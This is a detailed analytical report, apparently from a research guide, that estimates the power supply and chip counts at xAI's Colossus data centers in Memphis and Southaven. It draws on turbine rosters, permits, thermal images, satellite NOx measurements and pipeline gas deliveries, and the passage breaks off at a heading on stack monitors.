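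The September shortage was probably worse than it looks. On a 32°C day, 139 MW of turbines would deliver only about 120 MW, for a total of 128 to 170 MW with the grid. That could support roughly 63,000 to 84,000 H100s at peak load. Either some of the 100,000 chips weren't running yet or the cluster as a whole was drawing less than its maximum. The second explanation is quite possible, since Epoch AI estimates that large sites average 60 to 80 percent of peak power, which would be 117 to 156 MW here.

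For July 2025, Epoch AI added 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips to its estimate, bringing the site to 276,000 H100e and 476 MW of facility power. It lowered the total to 209,000 H100e for September and October because xAI had removed some air-cooled chillers before finishing the new cooling towers. In September, the site also had only about 397 MW of power, too little to run all of its chips at peak load, because the unpermitted turbines were gone and the second 150 MW from the grid was not yet available. Cooling and electricity both seem to have limited the site that fall, though the chips could have stayed installed and run more slowly.

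By May 2026, the grid could supply 300 MW of the 476 MW needed, leaving 176 MW for the turbines. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the gap is 108 MW. The 12 remaining turbines may therefore be needed on the busiest days as well as in outages. Average use is between 286 and 381 MW, and the grid might cover almost all of that, so the chamber's description was much more plausible than in 2025.

Epoch AI's figures aren't a fully independent test, because its sources for the site include the utility's disclosure, the turbine permit and SELC's appeal. The breakdown of chips, however, comes from Elon Musk. Anthropic has since provided another check. When Anthropic rented the whole site in May 2026, it announced more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which is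 reasonable for IT power. The 300 MW happens to equal the grid connection, but it can't be the total for the facility, because a chip and its share of the cooling would need around 2 kilowatts.

### How good each estimate would have been

At a peak PUE of 1.4, an H100 needs about 2.03 kilowatts of facility power, and the H200s at the site need about the same. Dividing each figure by 2.03 kilowatts gives the number of chips an analyst would have estimated at the time. The comparison uses Epoch AI's nearest count, except for 2026, where it uses the total from xAI's earlier reports, roughly 230,000 physical chips.

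| Evidence | Power (MW) | Estimated chips | Reported chips | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of August 2024, wrong ratings | 99 | 49,000 | 100,000 | −51% |
| The same 18 turbines, correct ratings | 139 | 68,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Permit application, January 2025 | 247 | 121,000 | 200,000 | −39% |
| 35 turbines counted from the air, March 2025 | 421 | 207,000 | 200,000 | +4% |
| Grid connection alone, May 2025 | 150 | 74,000 | 200,000 | −63% |
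| 15 permitted turbines plus the grid, May 2025 | 397 | 195,000 | 200,000 | −2% |
| All 35 turbines plus the grid, May 2025 | 571 | 281,000 | 200,000 | +40% |
| 12 permitted turbines, April 2026 | 198 | 97,000 | 230,000 | −58% |
| 12 turbines plus the grid, May 2026 | 498 | 245,000 | 230,000 | +6% |

The aerial count gave a very close estimate, but partly by luck. It left out grid power, which made the estimate too low, and made no allowance for spare turbines, which made it too high. Counting only 65 to 76 percent of nameplate capacity as reliable, as at the off-grid plants discussed earlier, would have given 135,000 to 157,000 chips. That method is more careful, but it would have been less accurate here because xAI kept almost nothing in reserve. On the thermal flight, 33 of the 35 stacks were hot, which was a good reason not to subtract a quarter of the fleet as spares.

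The permit alone was a poor guide to the cluster's size, but adding the grid connection made it a good one. In January 2025, however, an analyst couldn't have known when the 150 MW of grid power would arrive, and on May 20 other turbines were still on site. Adding all 35 turbines to the new grid supply gives the largest overestimate in the table, because the grid was replacing some of them.

xAI's own announcements would have done worse than most of these estimates. In December 2024, Fortune reported, the company said that Colossus would have some 1 million chips. If they were all H100s, they would need about 2 GW, more than four times the supply that Colossus 1 had in mid-2026. The company may have been counting future sites under the same name, which an estimate tied to one address avoids.

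The 2026 estimate is close on the number of chips but less accurate on computing capacity. Treating all 245,000 chips as H100s gives 245,000 H100e, 11 percent below Epoch AI's 276,000. The estimate is lower because it counts the 30,000 B200s as H100s, though each does about two and a half times as much work as an H100.

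## Tracking a turbine fleet over time: xAI's Colossus 2 in Southaven

The turbine fleet at Colossus 2 is much better documented than the one at Colossus 1, which analysts had to reconstruct from photographs. On July 30, 2026, Mississippi's regulators made an agreement with MZX Tech LLC, the xAI subsidiary that runs the turbines in Southaven. An appendix to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists all 69 turbines, with each one's model, nameplate capacity, expected local output, arrival date and retirement date. Readers can use this list to calculate the fleet's total capacity on any day since August 2025.

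The list exists because xAI needed more time. The state's 2025 letter had exempted each turbine from permits for less than 12 months. The first turbines were about to reach that limit, but supply problems had delayed their permanent replacements. The order lets 13 turbines stay past their 12 months, until the end of 2026, and sets a shutdown deadline for every turbine. Environmental groups objected that this would allow another year of "illegal air pollution", according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*.

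### Reading the roster

| Model | Turbines | Nameplate each (MW) | Total nameplate (MW) | Total expected local output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar SMT-130 | 14 | 16.48 | 231 | 182 |
| GE TM2500 | 34 | 20 to 30 | 915 | 890 |
| Mitsubishi FT8 | 21 | 30 | 630 | 630 |
| **All** | **69** | | **1,776** | **1,702** |

The FT8, like the TM2500, is an aeroderivative turbine.

The TM2500s' capacity would be the hardest to estimate from a photograph. A current TM2500 is rated at about 35 MW, but xAI's units span four generations, and the oldest are listed at 20 or 25 MW. Assuming 35 MW for all 34 would give 1,190 MW, which is 30 percent too high.

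A footnote in the order bases "expected local output" on 59°F (15°C) and 60 percent humidity. That is mild weather, and manufacturers rate their turbines at the same temperature. On a 35°C afternoon, the rule of thumb of 0.7 percent per degree would take off another 14 percent and leave about 1,460 MW. Because the rating temperature is the same, weather can't explain why the SMT-130 drops from 16.48 MW to 13 MW, and the order gives no reason. These are the only turbines in the fleet with SCR, which reduces output slightly because the exhaust has to push through the catalyst, but a fifth of the output seems far too much for that.

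The two columns clear up a conflict in earlier documents. According to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), xAI's consultant told the state in September 2025 that the first 18 turbines had a capacity of 400.5 MW, then in November gave figures that added up to only 354 MW. The roster lists the same 18 at 405 MW of nameplate capacity and 364 MW of expected output, so the consultant had probably switched from nameplate capacity to expected output. The NAACP's total for 27 turbines, 495 MW, is 10 MW below the roster's expected output, the same gap as for the first 18. That total is therefore probably expected output too, with a small revision since.

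### The capacity timeline

| Date | Turbines on site | Nameplate (MW) | Expected local output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | 18 | 405 | 364 |
| January 6, 2026 | 27 | 576 | 505 |
| March 31 | 34 | 786 | 715 |
| April 30 | 43 | 1,041 | 970 |
| May 31 | 58 | 1,461 | 1,387 |
| June 30 | 60 | 1,506 | 1,432 |
| July 15 | 69 | 1,776 | 1,702 |

The fleet grew in bursts. Between March 24 and May 9, xAI added 31 turbines with 885 MW of nameplate capacity, about two every three days. A satellite image from mid-March would have missed 60 percent of the capacity present in mid-May.

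The July peak of 1.70 GW is a little misleading because it probably counts both old turbines and their replacements. Nine FT8s, with a combined expected output of 270 MW, arrived between July 9 and July 15, the last day the order allowed new turbines. The 11 turbines that had to stop in August had a combined expected output of 273 MW, so the new ones look like replacements that arrived a month early. For most of the summer, 1.43 GW is a better estimate of the power xAI planned to have.

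The roster gives the date xAI added each turbine to the site, which may be well before the turbine first ran. In December 2025, the consultant told the state that the nine newest turbines wouldn't operate until they had pollution controls. The timeline therefore gives an upper limit on the generating capacity ready on any given day.

### Checking the public counts

Before the order, outsiders had several counts of the fleet, which the roster makes it possible to grade.

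| Count | Date | Turbines counted | Turbines on the roster that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial photograph in the NAACP's notice | October 31, 2025 | 18 | 18 |
| Aerial image in the NAACP's notice | February 9, 2026 | 27 | 27 |
| State's figure for additions, plus the first 27 | May 2 | 46 | 51 |
| Court filings | Mid-May | 57 | 58 |
| Cleanview's satellite count | Mid-May | 59 | 58 |
| The Next Web, from regulators' emails | July 14 | 59 | 67 |

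Cleanview's count from the pictures was off by only one turbine in May, although its capacity estimate of about 1.3 GW was 11 percent below nameplate. The count in the filings that IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* describes was also off by one.

Counts from official correspondence were less accurate. The state said that xAI had added 19 turbines between March 25 and May 2, according to Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*, but the roster lists 23 arrivals in that period. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) correctly reported that the fleet had more than doubled since the winter. But the emails behind its count seem to have been about a month old, so it probably missed the six turbines that arrived in the week before publication and the seventh that arrived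 that day.

### The gigawatt announcement of January 2026

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk posted on X that Colossus 2 was operational. He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised an upgrade to 1.5 GW in April. The text of the post is in a footnote to the NAACP notice.

Epoch AI disagreed on X two days later, writing that the site didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter, and would probably reach 1 GW in May. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, 3DTested's copy of a Tom's Hardware article, quotes the post and puts the cooling capacity at 350 MW. The article misdates Musk's announcement to January 19, the date of Epoch AI's reply.

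The turbines are a separate test of the claim, and an unusually clean one. The site had no large grid connection to add: Cleanview finds that all of its power came from the turbines in Southaven. In mid-January there were 27 of them, with an expected output of 505 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that supports:

505 MW ÷ 1.4 = 361 MW of IT power

Cooling has to remove roughly as much heat as the servers use in electricity, so 350 MW of cooling means about 350 MW of IT power. The two estimates differ by only 3 percent, even though one is based on equipment at the data center and the other on a list of turbines across the state line. The close match is partly luck, since a peak PUE of 1.2 would have raised the turbine-based estimate to 421 MW. But no reasonable PUE would raise it to a gigawatt. Cold air might have increased the turbines' output by a tenth, but the site would still have had little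 more than half the power Musk claimed.

In chips, 350 MW of IT power is enough for about 168,000 GB200s, less than a third of the 550,000.

Musk's post names Colossus 2 and calls it operational, and on that reading it was wrong. He may have been thinking of the finished design, or of Colossus 1 and 2 together. Colossus 1 had about 397 MW of supply at the time, which brought the two sites to 973 MW if every turbine ran at nameplate.

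Nameplate capacity in Southaven passed 1 GW on April 28 and expected output did so on May 1, so Epoch AI's forecast of May was very accurate. Its previous forecast, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, was less accurate, as it expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of facility power in February. Musk promised 1.5 GW for April, but the turbines didn't reach that until June 10, and then only in nameplate capacity.

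### What the thermal images added

A roster can't show whether a machine is on. Two sets of thermal images, taken before and after New Year, give some idea.

On October 31, 2025, a SouthWings flight photographed the 18 turbines then on site. According to the NAACP, at least nine were running: five SMT-130s and four TM2500s. Those nine have a combined nameplate capacity of 182 to 197 MW, about half of the fleet's.

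In late January 2026, less than two weeks after Musk's post, a drone from the newsroom Floodlight found 15 of the 27 turbines running. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* doesn't break these down by model, but the roster sets limits on what they could have produced:

- **The 15 smallest turbines:** 14 SMT-130s and one 25 MW TM2500, for 256 MW.
- **The 15 largest turbines:** all 13 TM2500s and two SMT-130s, for 378 MW.

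A gigawatt site running at 60 percent of its capacity, the low end of Epoch AI's range for large data centers, would need 600 MW, more than the turbines that were hot that day could have supplied. A site with 350 MW of IT power would need 490 MW at its peak and 294 to 392 MW on average, which fits the images well.

A thermal image shows only one moment, and xAI could have had the other 12 turbines off for repairs or while waiting for their pollution controls. Still, almost every turbine at Colossus 1 was hot, while about half of those at Southaven were cold on both dates. An analyst with only the turbine count and the thermal images would have had good reason to discount Southaven's nameplate total.

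### More turbines than the chips seem to need

By summer the situation had reversed, and the turbines could supply more power than the chips appeared to use. The table converts the turbines' expected output to IT power, assuming a peak PUE of 1.4, and compares it with Epoch AI's estimates.

| Date | Expected turbine output (MW) | IT power it could support (MW) | Epoch AI's IT power (MW) | Share |
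|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 19, 2026 | 505 | 361 | 350 | 97% |
| June 15 | 1,432 | 1,023 | 850 | 83% |
| August 12 | 1,702 | 1,216 | 946 | 78% |

The June figure comes from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI checked it against a filing by SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, and against a calculation from the turbines. The filing implied at least 830 MW, and the calculation gave about 900 MW. In August, Epoch AI estimated 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e. All the chips are Blackwells, each equal to about 2.53 H100e, so there would be roughly 440,000 of them.

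According to the filing, at least 220,000 additional GB300 chips will need over 400 MW. Subtracting that from Epoch AI's 830 MW leaves about 430 MW for the chips already there, enough for about 235,000. The two groups add up to 455,000 chips, close to the August estimate. Adding the 220,000 chips to the company's January figure of 550,000 gives 770,000, which is too high. At peak load, that many chips would need about 1,930 MW even with a peak PUE of 1.2, more than all 69 turbines could generate.

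So why did xAI have 1,776 MW of turbines for a site that probably needed between 1,135 and 1,324 MW?

Most of the gap between the site's nameplate capacity and its estimated facility power is spare capacity that an off-grid plant needs. The estimated facility power is 64 to 75 percent of nameplate capacity, and the off-grid plants discussed earlier were designed for 65 to 76 percent. Hot weather reduces turbine output, which removes much of the margin. If the fleet could produce only 1,460 MW on a 35°C afternoon and the site needed 1,324 MW, xAI had fewer than five 30 MW machines to spare. Under the same conditions, the June fleet, which lacked the nine new FT8s, would have fallen about 90 MW short.

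The overlap between old and new turbines explains some of the rest. By August 29, after the first retirements, expected output was back to 1,429 MW, and the estimated load was 79 to 93 percent of that.

Unfinished halls probably matter too, though more for the months ahead. In June the third building's roof was only half complete, and Epoch AI projects that the site will grow to 1,531 MW of IT power in the first quarter of 2027. Turbines that arrived in July could easily have come before the servers they will power. They might also supply a building that some sources count separately. The NAACP treats xAI's data center on Stateline Road, just south of Colossus 2, as "Colossus III", and in February nobody outside the company knew how xAI would power it. Dividing the turbines' total output by the number of chips in the first two buildings would then overstate the power each chip uses.

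Part load is a weaker explanation because, as with diesel generators, the unused output is already part of the reserve. Operators may well run many turbines below full output so that they can respond if one trips or a training run suddenly draws more power.

The gap may also be smaller than the table suggests. Epoch AI expects most of its estimates to be correct within a factor of 1.4, and 946 MW and 1,216 MW differ by less than that. The off-grid ratio seems like the best single correction. Applying it to the July nameplate total gives 395,000 to 462,000 GB200s, a range that includes Epoch AI's figure of roughly 440,000 chips.

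### The permit for 41 other turbines

In March 2026, the state's permit board approved a PSD permit for a different power plant at the same address, with 41 permanent turbines. Cleanview lists 17 Titan 130s, 16 Titan 350s and eight ProEnergy PE6000s, totaling roughly 1.2 GW. At the ratings used for these models elsewhere, the total is about 1,265 MW.

The plant's emissions imply nearly the same capacity. Floodlight, citing the application, reports that the plant could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Six million tons corresponds to about 1,240 MW of simple-cycle turbines running all year. The capacity and running hours therefore both fit a plant meant for daily power, which is how the agreed order describes it.

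The permit was a good description of the plant that xAI wanted to build. As a measure of the power on site, it was wrong by an amount that depended on the month:

| Date | Temporary turbines on site (MW nameplate) | Error from using the permit's 1,200 MW |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 405 | +196% |
| March 11, 2026 | 576 | +108% |
| End of April 2026 | 1,041 | +15% |
| July 15, 2026 | 1,776 | −32% |

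The near match in April was a coincidence. None of the 41 turbines was there yet, and Cleanview still found none in mid-May.

The permit would have been an equally poor guide to timing. Since an owner isn't supposed to build before getting the permit, a reader would naturally have assumed that power came after March 2026. The first temporary turbines arrived on August 1, 2025, seven months earlier, while the first permanent ones seem to have arrived about seven months later. An estimate of xAI's computing capacity based only on the permit would have shown the site without power the whole time it was growing to several hundred thousand chips.

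Adding the permit's capacity to the roster's gives about 3 GW, which is also wrong, because xAI has to shut down the temporary turbines as the permanent ones take over. The names make double counting more likely, because an SMT-130 is a Titan 130 on a trailer. Someone who read "Titan 130" in the permit and then saw 14 of them from the air might reasonably conclude that construction of the permanent turbines had begun.

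### When xAI applied

Published dates for the permit application range from July 2025 to January 2026, which matters when using the application to date the project. The NAACP cites a document dated July 2025. According to other accounts, MZX Tech applied in August. Floodlight wrote that xAI was "applying in January".

July and August are probably both right, because a consultant can date an application in one month and file it in the next. The agreed order supports this, since it describes a process of approximately seven months that ended on March 11, 2026, and so began in the first half of August. The January date is for a later step, the state's release of the draft permit for public comment on January 16, according to the NAACP's *Letter of Protest on Election Day hearing* (2026). Most people first heard of the 41 turbines then.

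The application was therefore at least five months old when the public could comment on it. Someone checking only public notices would have learned in January of a 1.2 GW plant, when 27 other turbines were already on the site.

### What is left in December 2026

The retirement dates make it possible to run the timeline forward. These totals assume that every temporary turbine runs until its deadline:

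| Period | Temporary turbines allowed to run | Nameplate (MW) | Expected local output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 29 to December 17, 2026 | 58 | 1,486 | 1,429 |
| December 18 to 31, 2026 | 56 | 1,431 | 1,379 |
| From January 1, 2027 | 42 | 1,200 | 1,197 |
| From April 1, 2027 | 35 | 990 | 987 |
| From June 1, 2027 | 11 | 315 | 315 |
| From July 15, 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So far xAI appears to have kept to the schedule. On August 31 the company, by then called SpaceXAI, announced that it had powered down 11 of the 69 turbines, the number due by August 28. Corder, in *SpaceXAI powers down 11 of 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility*, quotes its promise to remove the others over the next year. Hardiman (2026) describes the 11 as already removed in the headline *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*. The difference matters when counting turbines in overhead images,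 because the order only requires a turbine to stop running by its retirement date. A photograph from September could show all 69 turbines even if the company had met the deadline.

A company announcement is fairly weak evidence, but better evidence should exist because the order requires MZX Tech to report to the state every two weeks on which turbines it has deactivated. Those reports would show whether xAI retired any turbines early. A request for them should include the site's number in the state's database, 12592. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's database entry, *MZX Tech LLC*, has a start date in April 2000, long before xAI existed, so the number probably belongs to the site, and older files under it may be about a previous owner.

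xAI has also begun installing the permanent plant. At the start of November, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reported that xAI was using eight such turbines with state permits. The permit includes exactly eight PE6000s, which are aircraft-derived. TM2500s are also converted jet engines, but they have no permits. If the eight reported turbines are the PE6000s, they add about 376 MW, which would bring the site to roughly 1,860 MW of nameplate capacity in early December, more than at the July peak and with fewer turbines.

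The board upheld the permit against a challenge after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

xAI will need the permanent turbines soon. On January 1 the temporary fleet drops to 1,197 MW of expected output, which is below the 1,324 MW that the August chips would need at peak load with a PUE of 1.4. The eight new turbines would cover that gap, but not the growth Epoch AI projects for early 2027. To run 1,531 MW of IT power, the site would need between 1,840 and 2,140 MW, and it could reach that only with much of the permanent plant running beside the remaining temporary turbines.

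The temporary turbines have to be off by mid-July 2027. The 41 permanent ones could then support about 900 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4, or 1,050 MW at 1.2, if none were kept as spares. Both figures are far below the projection for the previous winter, so either xAI will get another source of power or the projection is too high. In May 2025 the Memphis utility said it had discussed options for up to 1.1 GW of grid power at the Colossus 2 site but had no final request from xAI. A new substation there would be a better sign of the site's size in late 2027 than anything in the current air permit.

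## Measuring whether the turbines are running, and at what output

In July 2026, xAI had about 1.7 GW of turbines in Southaven, but we can't tell from a list of installed turbines how much electricity they generated. Some may have been spares or installed before the servers they were meant to power, so assuming they all ran at full output would overstate both the campus's power and its number of chips.

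Thermal images, such as those in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026), show only which turbines are hot at one moment. Data on operating hours and gas deliveries, satellite measurements of pollution, and readings from monitors in the exhaust stacks can cover weeks or months. For xAI's temporary turbines, outsiders have all of these except the stack readings.

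### Operating hours

On July 10, 2026, xAI's consultant sent Mississippi regulators a table of how many hours each turbine ran in June. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used the table to estimate the fleet's output and emissions. June has 720 hours, which gives these shares:

| Model | Turbines | Hours run in June | Share of possible hours |
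|---|---|---|---|
| TM2500, Gen 6 | 7 | 4,093 | 81% |
| SMT-130 (with SCR) | 14 | 7,139 | 71% |
| TM2500, Gen 7 | 5 | 2,165 | 60% |
| M35 and JT35 | 4 | 1,673 | 58% |
| TM2500, Gen 8 | 11 | 4,260 | 54% |
| TM2500, Gen 2 and Gen 4 | 6 | 1,073 | 25% |
| FT8 | 12 | 1,036 | 12% |
| **All** | **59** | **21,439** | **50%** |

The model names differ slightly from those in July's agreed order because the state corrected the list in September. The corrected list also shows that one turbine never arrived, so the fleet peaked at 68 turbines, not 69.

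xAI used the turbines very unevenly. The 12 FT8s have a nameplate capacity of 360 MW, but they ran for only about an eighth of the month. They were probably spares, or had arrived before the servers that needed them. Either way, much of the fleet's capacity in June was not in regular use.

Hours alone don't give output, because a turbine can run at part load. Qiang and colleagues assumed that each turbine generated 80 percent of its rated output while running. They also applied June's operating rates to April, May and July, and estimated that the fleet generated 1,726,265 MWh over the four months:

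1,726,265 MWh ÷ 2,928 hours = 590 MW

A rough check gives nearly the same answer. The fleet's average capacity over those months was 1,473 MW, and in June the turbines ran 50.5 percent of the time:

1,473 MW × 50.5% × 80% = 595 MW

This confirms the arithmetic but not the assumed load of 80 percent, which nobody has measured. The paper's range of 60 to 100 percent gives 440 to 740 MW.

For June alone, the same method gives about 640 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 850 MW of IT power that month, which implies a facility power of 1,020 to 1,190 MW. The campus would then have averaged 53 to 62 percent of its capacity, around the bottom of Epoch AI's usual range of 60 to 80 percent. The turbines may have run at more than 80 percent load, or some of the chips may not have been working yet.

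### Two satellite studies

NASA's TEMPO instrument measures nitrogen dioxide (NO2), one of the two gases that make up NOx, over the United States hourly during daylight. It is in geostationary orbit, so it can observe the same place all day. Each pixel covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometers, which is too coarse to distinguish individual turbines but fine enough to show a plume from a large plant.

Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used TEMPO to estimate how much NOx the Southaven turbines emit:

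1. They discarded cloudy images and those with little wind, then rotated the rest so that the wind always blew in the same direction. Averaging these over two weeks strengthens the plume and weakens random noise.
2. They subtracted the average pattern from before the turbines arrived, which removes most of the pollution from Memphis traffic and industry.
3. They added up the NO2 along lines across the plume, then multiplied by the wind speed and by 1.38 to account for the other gas in NOx.
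4. They tested the method on seven US power plants with continuous monitors in their stacks. It gave figures that were too low by an average factor of 1.78, so they multiplied the Southaven estimates by that number.

The plume first appeared in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kilograms of NOx an hour. After February 2026, the average was:

489 kg/h × 1.78 = 870 kg/h, with an error of ± 165

Emissions peaked in August at about 1,250 kg an hour. Average emissions were about 19 times the 47 kg an hour that Gauld and colleagues calculated for the 41 permanent turbines in xAI's March 2026 permit. The temporary fleet is therefore much dirtier than the plant meant to replace it, but this doesn't mean xAI broke the permit's limits, because they don't apply to the temporary turbines.

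Qiang and colleagues also used TEMPO, but used it to measure the change in NO2 rather than an emission rate. They took the average NO2 within 5 kilometers of the turbines and subtracted the average for a similar area 10 to 20 kilometers away. They then compared each image from 2026 with images from the same date and hour in 2024 and 2025. Over 113 days between April and July, the difference between the two areas rose by an amount equal to about 49 percent of the earlier NO2 level near the turbines.

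To see how unusual that was, they used a second satellite instrument, TROPOMI, to compare Southaven with 655 other urban locations. They scored each location by how far its 2026 level departed from its own history. Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location exceeded 1.82. The highest score at any location from 2020 to 2025 was 2.68.

The rise also extended downwind, faded with distance and grew as the fleet expanded. A TVA gas plant is about 1.5 kilometers away, but its monitors recorded emissions of only around 20 kg an hour. Together the two studies leave little doubt that many of xAI's turbines were running.

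Qiang and colleagues estimated NOx emissions with an engineering inventory, mainly to estimate health damage. They multiplied each turbine's estimated output by an emission rate for that turbine model and got an average of 216 kg of NOx an hour from April to July.

### Why the estimates differ by a factor of four

The satellite estimate of 870 kg an hour is four times the inventory's 216. The periods differ a little, but that explains almost none of the gap. Qiang and colleagues made another estimate from gas deliveries for mid-July to September and got 181 to 309 kg an hour. Gauld and colleagues' August peak is also at least four times that.

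Neither paper accounts for the gap. Gauld and colleagues published first, and Qiang and colleagues don't cite their work.

The calibration explains at most part of the difference between the satellite estimate and the inventory. Without the factor of 1.78, the satellite estimate would still be 489 kg an hour, more than twice the inventory. The factor could be wrong for Southaven, because the seven test plants were in remote places and Southaven is on the edge of a city.

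More running time can't explain the gap either. Qiang and colleagues put the average capacity without SCR from April to July at 1,252 MW. If those turbines had run at full output day and night, the whole fleet would have emitted only about 580 kg an hour at the inventory's emission rates.

The turbines could emit more NOx than the inventory assumes. Those without SCR inject water to reduce NOx, and nobody has published stack tests showing how well this works in Southaven. The inventory relies on makers' specifications and generic EPA figures, supported by tests of two similar turbines in California. But EPA's generic rate for a gas turbine with no NOx control is roughly 1.6 kg per MWh. Even at that rate, these turbines would emit only around 740 kg an hour at the inventory's average output of about 460 MW. Emissions would get close to 870 kg an hour only if water injection failed across nearly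 the whole fleet.

A calculation in Qiang and colleagues' supplement makes the inventory look less secure, however. To rule out the TVA plant as the cause, they used a plume model to ask how much it would have to emit to produce the observed rise in NO2. The answer was about 65 times its reported emissions:

65 × 20.5 kg/h = about 1,330 kg/h

The paper uses this only to rule out the TVA plant as the source. But xAI's turbines are so close to the plant that they should need to emit a similar amount, which is six times the inventory figure and more than Gauld and colleagues' average. The second paper's satellite data therefore also disagree with its own inventory.

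Operating hours and gas deliveries support the inventory's output figure, so the error is probably in the amount of NOx per MWh, the conversion from NO2 in the air to emissions, or both. The satellite estimates seem likely to be too high, since they would require the turbines to emit more NOx per MWh than turbines with no controls. The two studies also use the same instrument, so their rough agreement isn't strong evidence that the inventory is wrong. Testing the exhaust of a few water-injected turbines would help a lot.

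### Turning NOx into megawatts

In principle, dividing a plant's measured NOx by its emission rate gives its output, as with the NOx limits in a permit. The inventory's average for turbines without SCR is 0.46 kg per MWh, so the satellite estimate implies an output in megawatts of:

870 ÷ 0.46 = about 1,900 MW

Gauld and colleagues put the average installed capacity of those turbines at 934 MW, so the implied output is twice what the plant could generate. Their capacity figure may be slightly low. The estimate averages 11 two-week periods, which fits March 1 to August 15, and the roster in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's order gives about 1,040 MW for those dates. The 934 MW figure matches an average that starts on February 1. Even at 1,040 MW, the implied output would exceed the plant's capacity.

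Choosing a different emission rate changes the answer enormously:

| Emission rate (kg per MWh) | Where it comes from | Output implied by 870 kg/h (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | Inventory, TM2500 Gen 4, 6 and 8 | 2,420 |
| 0.46 | Inventory, average without SCR | 1,890 |
| 0.66 | Inventory, models with no documented heat rate | 1,320 |
| 0.93 | Gauld and colleagues | 935 |

Only the last row gives a possible output, and only because Gauld and colleagues got 0.93 by dividing 870 kg an hour by the installed capacity. Dividing 870 by 0.93 just recovers that capacity. Their calculation also assumes that every turbine without SCR ran at full output all the time, which is a poor assumption because these turbines ran for only 44 percent of the possible hours in June. Gauld and colleagues noticed that emissions lagged behind the arrival of new turbines, which they took as a sign that only part of the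 fleet was operating.

Weather also makes it hard to estimate output from NO2 levels. Between spring and late summer 2026, the average capacity without SCR rose by 20 percent, but the increase in NO2 near the turbines became 2.4 times as large. Qiang and colleagues estimate that weaker winds, which let pollution build up, explain about a third of the change. An estimate that treated output as proportional to the NO2 increase would have shown the plant's output more than doubling.

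The mix of turbines also affects satellite readings. The 14 SMT-130s, which have SCR, generated about 22 percent of the electricity in the inventory but only about 2 percent of the NOx. They have to stop running at the end of December 2026. If nothing else changed, the plant would lose about a fifth of its output, but satellite readings would barely change.

NOx is therefore not yet a reliable measure of a plant's power output. It can show that a large fleet without SCR is running, and perhaps roughly when it started.

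### Pipeline gas

Gas deliveries are a better measure because a turbine's fuel use depends much less on its pollution controls, and not at all on where the wind blows the exhaust. Interstate pipeline companies in the United States publish a quarterly list of customers with the capacity each has reserved, and daily postings of the gas scheduled for each delivery point.

Reserved pipeline capacity is closer to a ceiling on gas use than a measure of it. Texas Gas Transmission, which supplies the Southaven site by pipeline, increased the site's contracted capacity on May 7, 2026, the same month the turbine fleet reached about 1.5 GW. The site's operator holds transport rights through 2035, so xAI evidently expects to need gas there long after the temporary turbines are gone.

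Scheduled gas is closer to actual use. Pipelines usually measure it in dekatherms, each equal to one MMBtu. Dividing a day's gas by 24 gives the hourly heat input, and dividing that by the heat rate gives megawatts, as with a permit.

Qiang and colleagues used scheduled gas from July 13 to September 30 to get their range of 181 to 309 kg of NOx an hour. Reversing their method, with the emission and heat rates they used, gives monthly averages of very roughly 180,000 to 207,000 MMBtu a day. For a delivery of 190,000 MMBtu a day and a heat rate of 11:

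190,000 ÷ 24 ÷ 11 = 720 MW

The estimated output depends on the heat rate. Qiang and colleagues tried 9, 11 and 13 MMBtu per MWh for the turbines without SCR. Using those values for the whole fleet gives 880, 720 and 610 MW. The middle heat rate is close to the US average for gas turbines, and the two similar machines in California averaged 10.2, so 720 MW is a reasonable central estimate, though perhaps a little low. The consultant's figure for most of the TM2500s, 8.35, would give nearly 950 MW, but it may use the lower heating value, in which case it would overstate the output.

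Pipeline records can also support an estimate of chips. If the campus averages 60 to 80 percent of its capacity, 720 MW implies a facility power of 900 to 1,200 MW. Epoch AI's August estimate implies 1,135 to 1,324 MW, so the ranges overlap. At 70 percent use and a peak PUE of 1.4, the gas would support:

720 MW ÷ 0.7 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.14 ÷ 1.83 kW = about 350,000 GB200s

That is 20 percent below Epoch AI's figure of roughly 440,000. The difference is small for a method that doesn't use the number of turbines, the size of the buildings or the company's statements about its chips.

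Scheduled gas doesn't exactly equal gas burned. A customer can take somewhat more or less than it scheduled on a given day, although the differences should mostly cancel over a month. A delivery point may also serve more than one user. This will become a problem in Southaven as the permanent turbines start, because the pipeline total could cover both plants. The two plants have different heat rates, and the permanent plant's SCR will mean that NOx no longer tracks gas use.

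The method doesn't work everywhere. Pipelines that stay within one state generally don't have to publish daily deliveries, and Texas, which has many of the planned gas plants, has a large network of these pipelines. If a campus buys its gas from a local utility, the published figure may also combine its use with the rest of the town's.

### Stack monitors

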